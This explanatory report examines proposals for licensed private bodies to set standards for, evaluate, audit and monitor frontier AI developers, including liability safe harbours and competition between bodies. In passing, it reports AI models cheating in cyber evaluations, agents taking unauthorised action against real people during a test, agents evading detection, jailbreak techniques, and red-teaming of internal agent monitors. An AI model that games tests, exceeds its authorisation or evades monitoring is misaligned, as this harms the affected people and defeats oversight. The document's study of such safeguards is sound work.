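# Private standard-setting, evaluation and auditing bodies for frontier AI: what they would do and how far their methods should be prescribed

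## What private governance bodies are and how the proposed system works

A private governance body is a non-government organisation with a government licence to set standards for AI developers and check that they meet them. Advocates propose these bodies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies (the frontier developers) train. Other industries already have private standard-setters and inspectors, but this proposal is unusual in how much of the work it would give to private bodies and how few instructions they would receive.

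In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy researcher Dean Ball would give private governance bodies "the vast bulk of the work". They would write technical standards, devise model evaluations, audit developers and monitor them. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. In an audit, which is broader, an outsider with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Monitoring takes place between audits and continues after a model's release. Ball foresees "minimal regulations or restrictions" on how the bodies do this work, apart from oversight by the public authority that licenses them, and adds that "this lack of prescriptive rules is very much by design". He expects advanced AI to change the work of regulating,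 and would rather have several organisations find out how than have a legislature guess in advance.

In an earlier essay, Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, Ball defines private governance as all governing that happens outside formal governments, including by families, insurers and the institutions that run financial markets. AI companies would take part, since nobody else knows enough about their systems, but he wants the bodies to include people from well beyond the companies, so the industry would not be governing itself. He concedes that this means trusting the AI field with a good deal of power, and calls it a risk worth taking.

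### The parties and the steps

A legislature first creates a licensing authority. Ball would prefer Congress to do this because the federal government has more of the relevant expertise, but he designed the scheme so that a single state could go first. In his version, the authority is a commission. At the federal level, some seats would go automatically to officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement and standards agency. Congress and the president would fill the others, ideally with people from outside government.

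The commission can approve or reject applications, investigate suspected negligence, and revoke licences, but it has no broad power to make rules. It assesses whether applicants have the technical ability to do the certifying they propose and whether they are independent of the industry. The system covers physical injury and the loss of physical or digital property. Ball proposes that the statute exclude other concerns, such as algorithmic bias, unless lawmakers also widen the legal protection offered to match.

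The commission can license as many bodies as it sees fit. Ball thinks it should license several so that they compete and some can specialise, for example in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Developers then decide whether to take part. A developer that opts in chooses a body, which certifies that the developer meets the body's published safety and security standards and audits it once a year to check that it still does. Ball leans towards supervising companies rather than individual models, because developers now adjust their models almost weekly and legal thresholds written for one way of building models missed the next one. In his plain-language version of the proposal, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that a developer may leave at any time and gives up only its legal protection by doing so.

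Developers would join because certification gives them a safe harbour, which is protection from certain lawsuits. In Ball's paper, it covers tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing a developer's models. It does not apply if the developer's conduct was legally reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it from a developer that stops complying. If the commission revokes the body's own licence, every developer under that body immediately loses protection. Ball intends this to deter developers from choosing a lax body.

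The commission audits the bodies periodically, and they have to renew their licences. A licence can be revoked for negligence, and Ball gives the example of a body that ignores a developer's failure to comply. A body would also have to stay independent of the companies it certifies while hiring people who understand their technology, many of whom will have worked for those companies and may own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, or capping the proportion of staff they make up, but he does not settle on any of these.

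### Tort liability, and why protection from it would attract developers

A tort is a wrongful act that injures someone or damages their property, and for which that person can sue. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law. The usual claim against a frontier developer would be that it was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could reasonably have foreseen.

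Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to empty a pensioner's bank account. The fraudster is plainly at fault but has disappeared, while the company that trained the model is easy to find and has a great deal of money. Ball thinks this will lead victims to sue frontier developers, however small the developers' share of the blame. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. Anyone Manus injured would find Anthropic by far the easiest party to sue.

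Developers would also find their legal exposure hard to estimate for two other reasons. Foreseeability normally limits negligence claims, but people use intelligence in everything they do, so it is difficult to name a misuse of a general-purpose model that its developer could not have foreseen. And judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the standard of care, in whatever order the cases arrived. Ball compares frontier developers to telephone and electricity companies, which are generally not liable for crimes their customers commit using the service. He wants frontier developers to have the same protection, with certification in place of lawsuits.

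The comparison is open to dispute, because the threat of a lawsuit is also what makes many companies careful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made this objection in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), its analysis of the first version of a state bill built on the same idea. It added that immunity leaves victims to absorb losses they did nothing to cause. The committee's example was a company that notices serious safety faults in a certified self-driving system, puts its cars on the road anyway, and owes nothing to the family of a pedestrian they kill. The objection applies more strongly to that bill than to Ball's paper. The bill shielded everyone from developer to user, except in cases of intentional misconduct, while Ball's paper excludes self-driving cars and withdraws protection for recklessness and gross negligence. Even under Ball's proposal, though, a certified developer would not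 be liable in tort if its ordinary carelessness led to misuse by somebody else.

The version in Ball's newsletter would protect a developer from all tort liability in the state. The protection in the paper is narrower, and the developer would still be liable for accidents on its premises, for breaches of statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection law, and for harm from its own use of a model, such as when a system escapes during internal testing and defrauds people.

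A legislature could also offer a weaker protection, a rebuttable presumption. Under the safe harbour, the pensioner's claim against a certified developer fails unless the developer's conduct was bad enough to forfeit protection. Under a rebuttable presumption, the claim goes ahead, but the court assumes the certified developer took reasonable care unless the pensioner proves otherwise. Someone suing for negligence normally has to prove it anyway, so the gain to the developer may be modest, and Ball expects some companies would decline to join on those terms. He allows for mixtures, such as a full safe harbour for incidents causing less than $500 million in property damage and only a presumption, or no protection, above that.

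Participation in a voluntary scheme depends heavily on how much developers value the liability shield. If they do not fear tort claims much, few will pay for standards and audits to gain protection from them. Ball now ranks tort liability among the most severe risks to AI innovation, a change from his view a year earlier, but adds that he could be wrong.

### Three kinds of rule

Ball's "prescriptive rules" are one side of a distinction that regulators draw in many fields. Fire safety in an office building is a simple example.

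A prescriptive rule specifies which steps, tests or designs people must use. For example, a fire code might require a building's owner to fit sprinklers a set distance apart and hang fire doors of a given thickness. An inspector can check this with a tape measure, but the rule may work badly in an odd-shaped building, and it stays in force after somebody invents a better sprinkler.

An outcome-based rule specifies a result but not how to achieve it. For example, a rule might require that everyone in a building be able to get out within four minutes, and the owner could comply with wider stairs, better alarms or fewer tenants. To enforce the rule before a fire occurs, the inspector needs a way to measure how long an evacuation would take.

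A process rule sets out how the responsible people organise themselves and report. For example, the inspector may not be the landlord's employee, must have access to every floor, and must send the findings to the fire service. The rule does not specify what the inspector tests.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield (2020) call the first kind prescriptive or "command-and-control" regulation and the second performance-based regulation. Their nearest equivalent to the process rule is management-based regulation, which requires a firm to assess its own risks, write a plan for managing them and follow it.

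Such rules could apply at two layers, because government makes rules for private governance bodies and the bodies make rules for developers. The dispute is about the rules government makes, and freedom of method, in Ball's sense, belongs to the body. A body that government leaves entirely free may still be as prescriptive as it likes towards its clients. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) imagine a private regulator of banks that dictates which algorithm a bank must use to protect its customers' data.

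Most of Ball's requirements for the bodies concern process. They must be independent of industry, publish standards, audit developers yearly and undergo periodic review by the commission. The outcome requirements are limited at first. The bodies must hold developers to "an elevated standard of care", which is a goal rather than a measure. Ball suggests that lawmakers could set numerical targets later, such as a number of incidents involving injury or property damage, once there are enough data on real harms. Until then, the commission would have to decide whether a body had been negligent without a list of required tests or a measured result.

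### Where the idea and its names came from

Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, set out the general model in 2017, and her 2020 paper with Clark, then at the AI company OpenAI, applied it to AI. They called it a regulatory market. They argued that governments lack the technical staff and speed to regulate AI well, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to anyone the public elects. They proposed that government decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them, and that every company in the field be required to buy the services of one.

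The 2023 paper gives the example of self-driving cars, for which government might set a maximum accident rate. To get and keep a licence, a private regulator has to show that the companies it regulates meet that rate. It competes for clients on cost and efficiency, because the licence already sets the required level of safety. Private regulators can use very different methods to check for the same outcome. In another of the paper's examples, seven regulators check that facial recognition works equally well for different demographic groups. Three audit developers' training data, three run statistical tests on the system in operation, and one convenes jury-like panels to decide whether the results are fair. Each country licenses whichever of the seven it trusts.

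Ball names Hadfield and Clark's work among his largest sources of inspiration, but he makes two changes. Hadfield and Clark require companies to buy the services of a private regulator, whereas Ball makes this voluntary and offers the safe harbour as an inducement. They also have government define the required outcomes before it licenses any regulator, whereas he leaves the targets for later. Both changes make the scheme easier to start, but they also remove the two features Hadfield and Clark relied on most to keep private regulators answerable to the public.

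Ball developed the proposal as a fellow of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private governance of AI, though he said that he had no hand in drafting any bill. He later worked in the White House, and Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he had agreed to lead a new team at OpenAI on its frontier AI policy and internal governance. Clark had by then co-founded Anthropic. Two of the three people most closely associated with the idea have therefore gone to companies that such bodies would certify, though this does not settle whether the idea has merit.

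Fathom took the idea to legislatures and sponsored California's SB 813, the bill that the Judiciary Committee criticised. In the spring of 2025, the bill called the bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), and according to the committee, Fathom hoped to become one. By the middle of that year, while Congress was debating a freeze on state AI laws, Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* used the term "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The bill used the new term by January 2026, when the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses summarised an amended version in *SB 813* (2026).

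The new name now has more than one meaning. Fathom uses it much as Hadfield and Clark would, for licensed experts who work out how to verify that AI companies have met safety goals set by government. California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, defines an IVO simply as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated for its expertise in assessing risk. The law contains no safe harbour or rebuttable presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

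## The work itself: standards, model evaluations, audits and monitoring

Each of the four tasks that Ball would give private governance bodies involves a series of technical decisions, and leaving methods open means letting the bodies make them. Suppose two licensed bodies, here called Alder and Birch, each have to find out whether a developer's new model could help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. Even if both are competent and honest, they can disagree at almost every step.

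Much of the safety work stays with the developer. Ball lists seven safeguards that a governance system should encourage, and thinks only the developer could take primary responsibility for them:

- checking training data for security vulnerabilities
- researching and applying ways to keep models under control and aligned with what people want
- hardening models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads)
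- watching for illicit requests from users
- publishing information about models, evaluations, risks and how the developer manages them
- giving government models to test for national security risks before release
- sharing data on how people use the models, so that government and the public can follow the effects on the economy and jobs

He does not claim the list of safeguards is complete. A private governance body would decide how much of each safeguard is enough and check that the developer has it.

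### Standards

A standard is a public document that sets a threshold for a risk the body has chosen and specifies the safeguards a developer must have once a model crosses it. The body needs little private access to developers to write one, because most of what it has to know, such as how attacks happen and what they cost, comes from security specialists and published research.

Alder and Birch interpret "novice" and "serious" differently. Alder's novice is a student who can program but has never studied security, and it counts an attack that closes a hospital as serious. Birch's novice is a small-time criminal who already buys hacking tools online, and it counts any theft above $1 million as serious. A model may add less to what Birch's novice can do, but stealing $1 million is also far easier than closing a hospital.

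They then have to decide what to measure the model against. Alder sets a fixed threshold and requires safeguards once novices can do a certain amount with the model. Birch measures how much the model adds to what novices can already get elsewhere, reasoning that restricting one model protects nobody if they can download another just as good. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. On those figures, a model that needed strict safeguards under Birch's standard in January might need none by August. Alder's standard would still require the developer to pay for safeguards, even though anyone could download an equally capable model.

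Alder prescribes the safeguards themselves. The developer must train the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, verify the identity of customers who want its security features, watch for misuse, and protect the model from theft. Birch's rule is outcome-based and requires the safeguards to withstand skilled testers for a set number of hours. Testers can measure this. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours from one generation of models to the next. But the measure depends on the testers' tools. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a target of ten hours set the month before would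 have required a different level of protection afterwards.

### Model evaluations

An evaluator designs a task, draws out the model's full ability, chooses a baseline for comparison, scores the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Government guidance leaves much of this to the evaluator. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on draft guidance in early 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". By August, NIST had also drafted a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

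The easiest test to run is a set of written questions about computer security, which a program can mark in minutes. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many steps. AISI uses both, and reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

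Alder chooses a range, which it can rerun quickly whenever the developer changes the model. But a range tests what the model can do alone, and the question was about novices. Birch instead runs an uplift study, in which some novices attempt the simulated attack with the model's help and others without it. This comes closer to answering the question but takes longer, costs more, and can understate the danger if the participants use the model badly. Evaluators have no agreed way to run such studies. NIST is taking comments on draft guidance about them until February 2027.

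The length of the test matters too. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* summarises a February 2026 workshop where panellists noted that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while some failures appear only over hundreds of exchanges. A novice planning an attack would probably talk to the model for days. Birch could give each participant an afternoon or a fortnight with the model, and the choice would affect both the cost and the result.

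Next, the evaluator tries to get the model to show what it can do. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so an evaluator usually wants a version without safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within NIST, models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Alder tests only the version without safeguards, because safeguards can fail. Birch also tests the released version, because that is the one most novices will use.

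The evaluator must also decide how much computing power to let the model use. AISI found that raising the usual caps changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the field appears to be advancing. AISI's main measure, the cyber time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate was for an 80% success rate and a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Alder caps spending at what a novice could afford. Birch allows ten times as much, because Ball and others expect the cost of any given ability to fall about tenfold in a year.

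The choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose Birch divides 150 novices into three equal groups. With only a search engine, 6 of 50 complete the simulated attack. With an older AI model that anyone can download, 12 do, and with the new model, 14 do. The new model adds 16 percentage points compared with the search engine, but only 4 compared with the older model. A body could also leave novices out and grade tasks by the skill a person needs to complete them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* did this in December 2025, when models were completing apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

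Scoring involves judgement. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and the evaluator has to decide whether a success the model got by cheating counts as a pass, a failure or neither. This is awkward in a hacking test, because much of hacking is finding ways in that the designer did not intend. For question sets, NIST guidance, as ExecutiveGov reported, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and each requires a different calculation.

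The body then decides whether the model has reached the threshold. If the threshold is a gain of 20 percentage points, Birch's measured gain of 16 points over the search engine falls short, but with 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 31 points. Birch goes by the best estimate and treats the model as below the threshold. Given the same data, Alder would treat it as above the threshold until a larger study ruled out a gain of 20 points. Neither rule is a mistake, but Alder will impose safeguards on some models that did not need them, and Birch will miss some that did.

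The tests can themselves be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It disclosed the incident and tightened the security of its tests. A body can cut its test network off from the internet entirely or allow some closely monitored access. Cutting it off is safer but less like the conditions in which an attacker would work.

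### Audits

To see how an audit works, suppose the developer claims that its software flags any customer who seeks help with a cyberattack, and that its staff suspend flagged accounts within a day.

The auditor first settles the scope. Alder looks only at this claim and this model. Birch examines the whole company, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their list of risks covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They argue that an auditor who tests one component can draw the wrong conclusion about the whole, and that even an unreleased model can do harm. Both points are sound, but for the same fee Birch will have less time than Alder to look at suspended accounts.

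The auditor then asks for documents, which for this claim would include the written policy, the logs of flagged accounts, and the minutes of the meeting at which managers approved the release. The auditor can also interview the engineers who run the monitoring software, preferably without their managers present, to help find out whether anyone follows the policy.

No auditor can read everything, so the next step is sampling. Suppose the software flagged 10,000 accounts last year, and two auditors, Alder and Birch, each check 200. Alder draws accounts at random and finds 12 that staff left open for more than a day, which suggests a failure rate of 6%, or about 600 accounts in all. Birch picks the accounts with the most alarming requests and finds three left open that long. Birch can't estimate the overall failure rate from this sample, but learns more about the cases most likely to end in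 an attack.

Neither sample includes the customers whom the software never flagged. To find out what it misses, somebody has to try to get past it. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI agents, has done this for a different kind of safeguard. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and contain AI agents inside the company, and METR reported that this found several new vulnerabilities. A body has to decide how to divide its budget between such attacks and reading records.

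Finally, the auditor writes up its findings and sets a remedy. Alder calls the 12 late suspensions a serious failure and withholds the certificate until the developer has fixed the process and passed a second check. Birch records the three it found as a defect and allows 60 days to fix it. The difference matters legally under Ball's proposal, because the developer's safe harbour depends on its certificate.

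All this takes far more access than writing a standard does. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff and see model internals, training processes, governance records, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. They suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Auditors also need their own secrecy rules. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

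The body must also decide how much the public can read. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Boards and executives would receive the full report, while outsiders could be given a redacted version. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but they had no editorial control. This arrangement is a workable compromise, though readers cannot know what a company held back.

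### Monitoring

An audit finding can be out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and users keep finding new uses for them. Between audits, a body can collect incident reports, review usage data, retest models after updates, and check on models a developer uses only internally.

Suppose the developer's software blocks a customer who has spent three days getting the model to plan a break-in, and no attack takes place. Alder wants this reported because near misses can expose a weak safeguard before an attack succeeds. Birch wants reports only of actual harm, fearing that reports of thousands of blocked requests would make the few that matter hard to find. They would also have to decide how to rank the reports they receive. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) rates incidents involving AI agents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended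 and by what it did to avoid detection. Its cases come from public documents, from companies that told METR privately, and from cheating in METR's own tests, so the number of incidents partly depends on how much each company discloses. The scale would also need changing to cover the blocked customer, because in that case the person overreached, not the agent.

To monitor usage, Birch asks the developer for monthly totals of flagged and suspended accounts. Alder wants to read a sample of the conversations, which would reveal much more but expose customers' private messages to a third party. Neither approach works well for open-weight models, because people run them on their own computers, where the developer usually cannot see what they ask. Ball acknowledges this problem but does not resolve it.

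When a developer updates a model, an evaluator has to decide whether its old results still count. Alder reruns a short automated test on every new version. Birch repeats its full study, but only after a major release or a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues would combine the approaches, with automated checks on whatever changes quickly, reviews after major events, and periodic deep assessments of things that change more slowly, such as safety culture. They would also have auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer held. A body using this method would still have to say which changes are important. In the cyber example, giving the model a tool to run programs might matter more than retraining it.

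Internal models are easy to overlook because a standard about novices doesn't cover models that novices can't access. A thief could still copy such a model, an employee could misuse it, or it could cause harm on its own as an agent. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that developers should disclose how they decide to build more capable models, what dangerous capabilities they find, and how they limit the risks of internal use. It also calls for stronger whistleblower protection, to give outsiders some assurance that companies follow these policies. Some outside checks already exist. For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An AISI team tries to defeat the software that AI companies use to monitor their internal agents.

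It is unclear whether a private governance body would have to do the same. Ball writes that supervision of companies could extend to every model they develop, including internal ones, but his safe harbour does not cover harm from a developer's own use. Alder could reasonably leave internal models out because its certificate gives no protection against liability for such harm, while Birch could just as reasonably include them because a stolen model would soon reach the novices the standard was about.

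### Passing information between competitors

The bodies could also pass lessons about safeguards between developers, which Ball calls an ancillary benefit. Most of his seven safeguards require research and scarce computing power, so developers would save effort by sharing what they learn. But they are competitors, and swapping information directly could break antitrust law. Ball concludes that a third party, which could be government or a private governance body, has to pass the information on. If a developer discovered a new way round its cyber safeguards, for example, it could tell its body, which would warn the others without naming the source.

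NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates this kind of exchange from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and is meant for collective learning, while an incident report is a formal notice to a designated government body. A private governance body that handled both would face a conflict, because a developer may be less candid about a weakness if the organisation it tells can also withdraw its certificate. Alder might therefore promise not to use shared information against the company that offered it, while Birch might refuse because it could end up certifying a developer it knows to be unsafe.

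The slides also cover information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, so licensed bodies are not the only organizations that could do this. Competition between licensed bodies would also complicate sharing. If Alder certifies two developers and Birch certifies three, a warning reaches all five only if the two rivals share it with each other, and Ball does not explain how they would.

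### Who does the work in 2026

No organisation does all four tasks for frontier AI today. The ones in the table below do parts of them.

| Name | Public or private | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Private non-profit | Model evaluations, reviews of developers' risk assessments, incident investigations | Findings |
| Apollo Research | Private | Model evaluations, especially for deception by AI systems | Findings |
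| AISI | UK government | Model evaluations, attacks on safeguards and internal monitoring | Findings |
| CAISI | US government | Model evaluations, voluntary guidelines | Findings |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard; private firms certify against it | How an organisation manages its AI | Certificate |
| AIUC-1 | Private standard from the AI Underwriting Company | AI agents that businesses use, with a link to insurance | Certificate |

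Evaluators and auditors differ in the last column. An evaluator with access to a model reports how the model behaved in tests, while an auditor gives a formal opinion that others may rely on when they buy, insure or sue. METR has been careful about the difference. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, explained that METR had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. Its work has since moved closer to auditing, though it still does not certify anyone. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, carried out two wider risk assessment exercises in 2026.

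The certificates reveal little about a model's ability to hack. A company can earn one under ISO/IEC 42001 by showing that it assesses its AI risks, assigns responsibility for them, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. These requirements are close to what Clark and Hadfield call management-based regulation, and they include no threshold for dangerous cyber ability. AIUC-1 is more concrete, but it covers the agents that businesses deploy, and the novice in the example might be using the underlying model directly.

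The public bodies depend on developers' cooperation. Developers chose to work with AISI, which had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The government has since renamed CAISI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes its agreements with developers as voluntary and its focus as "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and found that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

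Private evaluators depend on developers too, even when they take no money from them. METR relies mainly on donations and refuses funding from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free access to their models. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, it produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three were about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can test without permission. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators with non-public access usually get it through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that the developer can strongly influence the timing and scope of the evaluation and what the evaluator publishes.

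The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and describes AI safety claims as relying entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the government testing and METR's three independent reports. But the description is close to accurate for unreleased American models, which outsiders can test only if the developer agrees.

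Demand for auditors is about to grow because six companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitment is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. Established assessment firms are interested in the work. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) called the accord's arrangements for outside assessment a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. The question is fair, but Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if the answer were accreditation.

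## The case for leaving methods open

A legislature could make most of Alder's and Birch's choices for them by writing into law who counts as a novice, how many people take part in an uplift study and how many records an auditor reads. Ball, Hadfield and Clark think it should not. Ball compares the legislature's task to drafting a constitution, which sets out how people will settle disputes without settling them in advance. The case for leaving methods open rests on several independent arguments, some much better supported than others.

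### What government knows and how fast it can act

One argument is that the people who would write the tests know too little about the systems. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that regulators could study earlier technologies themselves, by buying a car and crashing it or using published chemistry to work out what a drug would do. Frontier developers, however, keep their methods secret and alone hold the data from millions of users, and no established science predicts what a new model will be able to do. An outsider who sends prompts to a chatbot may discover that it sometimes encourages self-harm, but not how often users raise the subject or whether the developer changed the model the next day. Hadfield therefore thinks it is almost impossible to write a law that specifies in any detail what developers should do.

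Ball expects any overseer to know less than the developers, but thinks the gap would be smaller for a specialised private body than for government. This step is weaker, because a private body also starts outside the company and has to negotiate for access, as METR does. Ball concedes in a footnote that the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable people despite government pay scales. The law can also narrow the gap directly. Hadfield would make developers register their most advanced models with government and disclose, in confidence, how much computing power and data went into them, what tests they ran, and what they know about the models' abilities and risks. So the argument from knowledge is strong against a legislature writing tests into statute, but much weaker against an expert agency with a right to see developers' records.

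China's government has prescribed tests anyway. In the 2026 version of their paper, Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions of each kind. Hadfield and Clark say the effect on the quality and cost of Chinese systems is unknown. The standard also measures something fairly easy to test, which is whether a model declines to discuss a subject. A question bank cannot show whether the model could help a novice shut down a hospital.

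The argument from speed has better evidence. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. A legislature might take two years to pass a rule and bring it into force. If the doubling time held for those two years, models would be completing tasks about 34 times as long as when drafting began, and a test hard enough to be informative at the start would be trivial by the end. Standards bodies can be slow too. Hadfield and Clark note that work on the detailed standards for the EU's AI Act began in May 2023 and was projected to finish in 2026.

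However, this argument applies only to rules that fix tests or thresholds, and many rules fix neither. A law can require a body to test every major release without prescribing how. An agency that could reissue its tests every few months would also have less of a problem than a legislature, and Hadfield and Clark themselves say that China's standards process moved quickly.

### AI as a tool for regulators

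Ball also expects advanced AI to change how regulators work. In *Putting Private Governance into Action*, his newsletter essay on the proposal, he calls AI "a governance technology" and compares asking today's policymakers to design AI regulation to asking the ancient Greeks for a Beethoven piano sonata. He suggests that AI might write new model evaluations automatically, that agents with tightly limited powers might monitor developers, and that software might draft contracts and settle disputes under them. Hadfield and Clark imagine a private regulator of self-driving cars that uses machine learning on the cars' data to identify behaviour likely to cause accidents.

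If a law required auditors to read 200 of the 10,000 flagged accounts in the earlier example, they would have to keep doing so even after software could reliably read all 10,000. Ball said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his "big concern" was that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic".

This favours private bodies only if they are better than government at inventing such tools. Ball argues that agencies adopt technology late and that Congress underfunds even work that both parties support. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips with old computer systems and too little money. The US testing centre's small budget supports his point. But Britain's better-funded AISI built an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks, so a public body can invent testing tools with enough resources.

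Hadfield and Clark put more weight on incentives. They doubt that engineers on a public payroll would have the incentives or support to take the risks that invention requires, whereas investors could back several private regulators at once and expect some to fail. They cite a Georgetown University estimate that only 2% of AI research is about safety, and they want a market that would fund more of it.

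Hadfield and Clark take their precedent from finance. After the 2008 crisis, governments imposed new stress tests and reporting duties on banks, and private firms built the software banks needed to comply. This example weakens the argument for leaving methods open, because detailed rules created the demand. They reply that most of this software only automated what regulators already required. They want private regulators to look for new ways of reaching a public goal, and a market for compliance software gives firms little reason to do that. There would still be the problem of telling from results which new ways were better.

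### Competition and specialisation

Ball observes that almost everybody assumes regulation must be a monopoly, though Americans distrust monopolies in most things. He thinks a regulator's rules tend to grow more complex and more expensive to follow, and that a private body that could lose clients to a rival would have a reason to keep its rules simple. The bodies he proposes would also compete with existing law, because a developer that found all of them too burdensome could leave and risk having to defend itself in court.

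This works best if someone has set how safe developers must be, as the government does in Hadfield and Clark's scheme. Without that target, a body may be cheaper because it checks less, and its clients have little reason to object unless they fear the body will lose its licence.

A competitive market also needs enough clients. Hadfield and Clark concede that it would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular type of AI. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. If three licensed bodies split those companies equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would probably cost it about half its income.

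Ball also wants several bodies because AI products differ. He imagines separate ones for open-weight models and for start-ups that build agents on heavily modified models, with others later for robotics or for models trained on biological data. These differences matter. Birch's monthly totals of flagged accounts, for example, are no use for open-weight models. But a public agency can also write separate rules for separate products. Ball answers that a single regulator tends to fit new products into its existing categories, which is plausible, though he does little to demonstrate it.

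Specialisation also works against competition. If only Alder certifies open-weight developers and only Birch certifies companies that sell agents, each has a monopoly in its own field. With so few frontier developers, the scheme can't have much specialisation and much competition at the same time.

Ball argues that competing bodies would not create a confusing patchwork of rules, since each developer would deal only with the body it had chosen. He makes an exception for methods that nearly everyone has to share. AI agents from different companies may need a common protocol to communicate, as websites do, and lawmakers might then make the most successful one compulsory. He would count that as a success, because the point of the experiment is to find out what deserves to become law.

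### A narrow public mandate

Ball's political argument draws on public choice economics, which studies regulators, lobbyists and politicians as people with interests of their own. He shares the usual worry that an industry will capture its regulator, but he is at least as worried about the influence of groups outside the industry. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and financial firms, which are among the best-organised interests in American politics. A central AI regulator with broad powers would give them all one place to lobby. They might ask it to slow AI development, or to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work. Ball cites a Nevada bill in connection with such review requirements.

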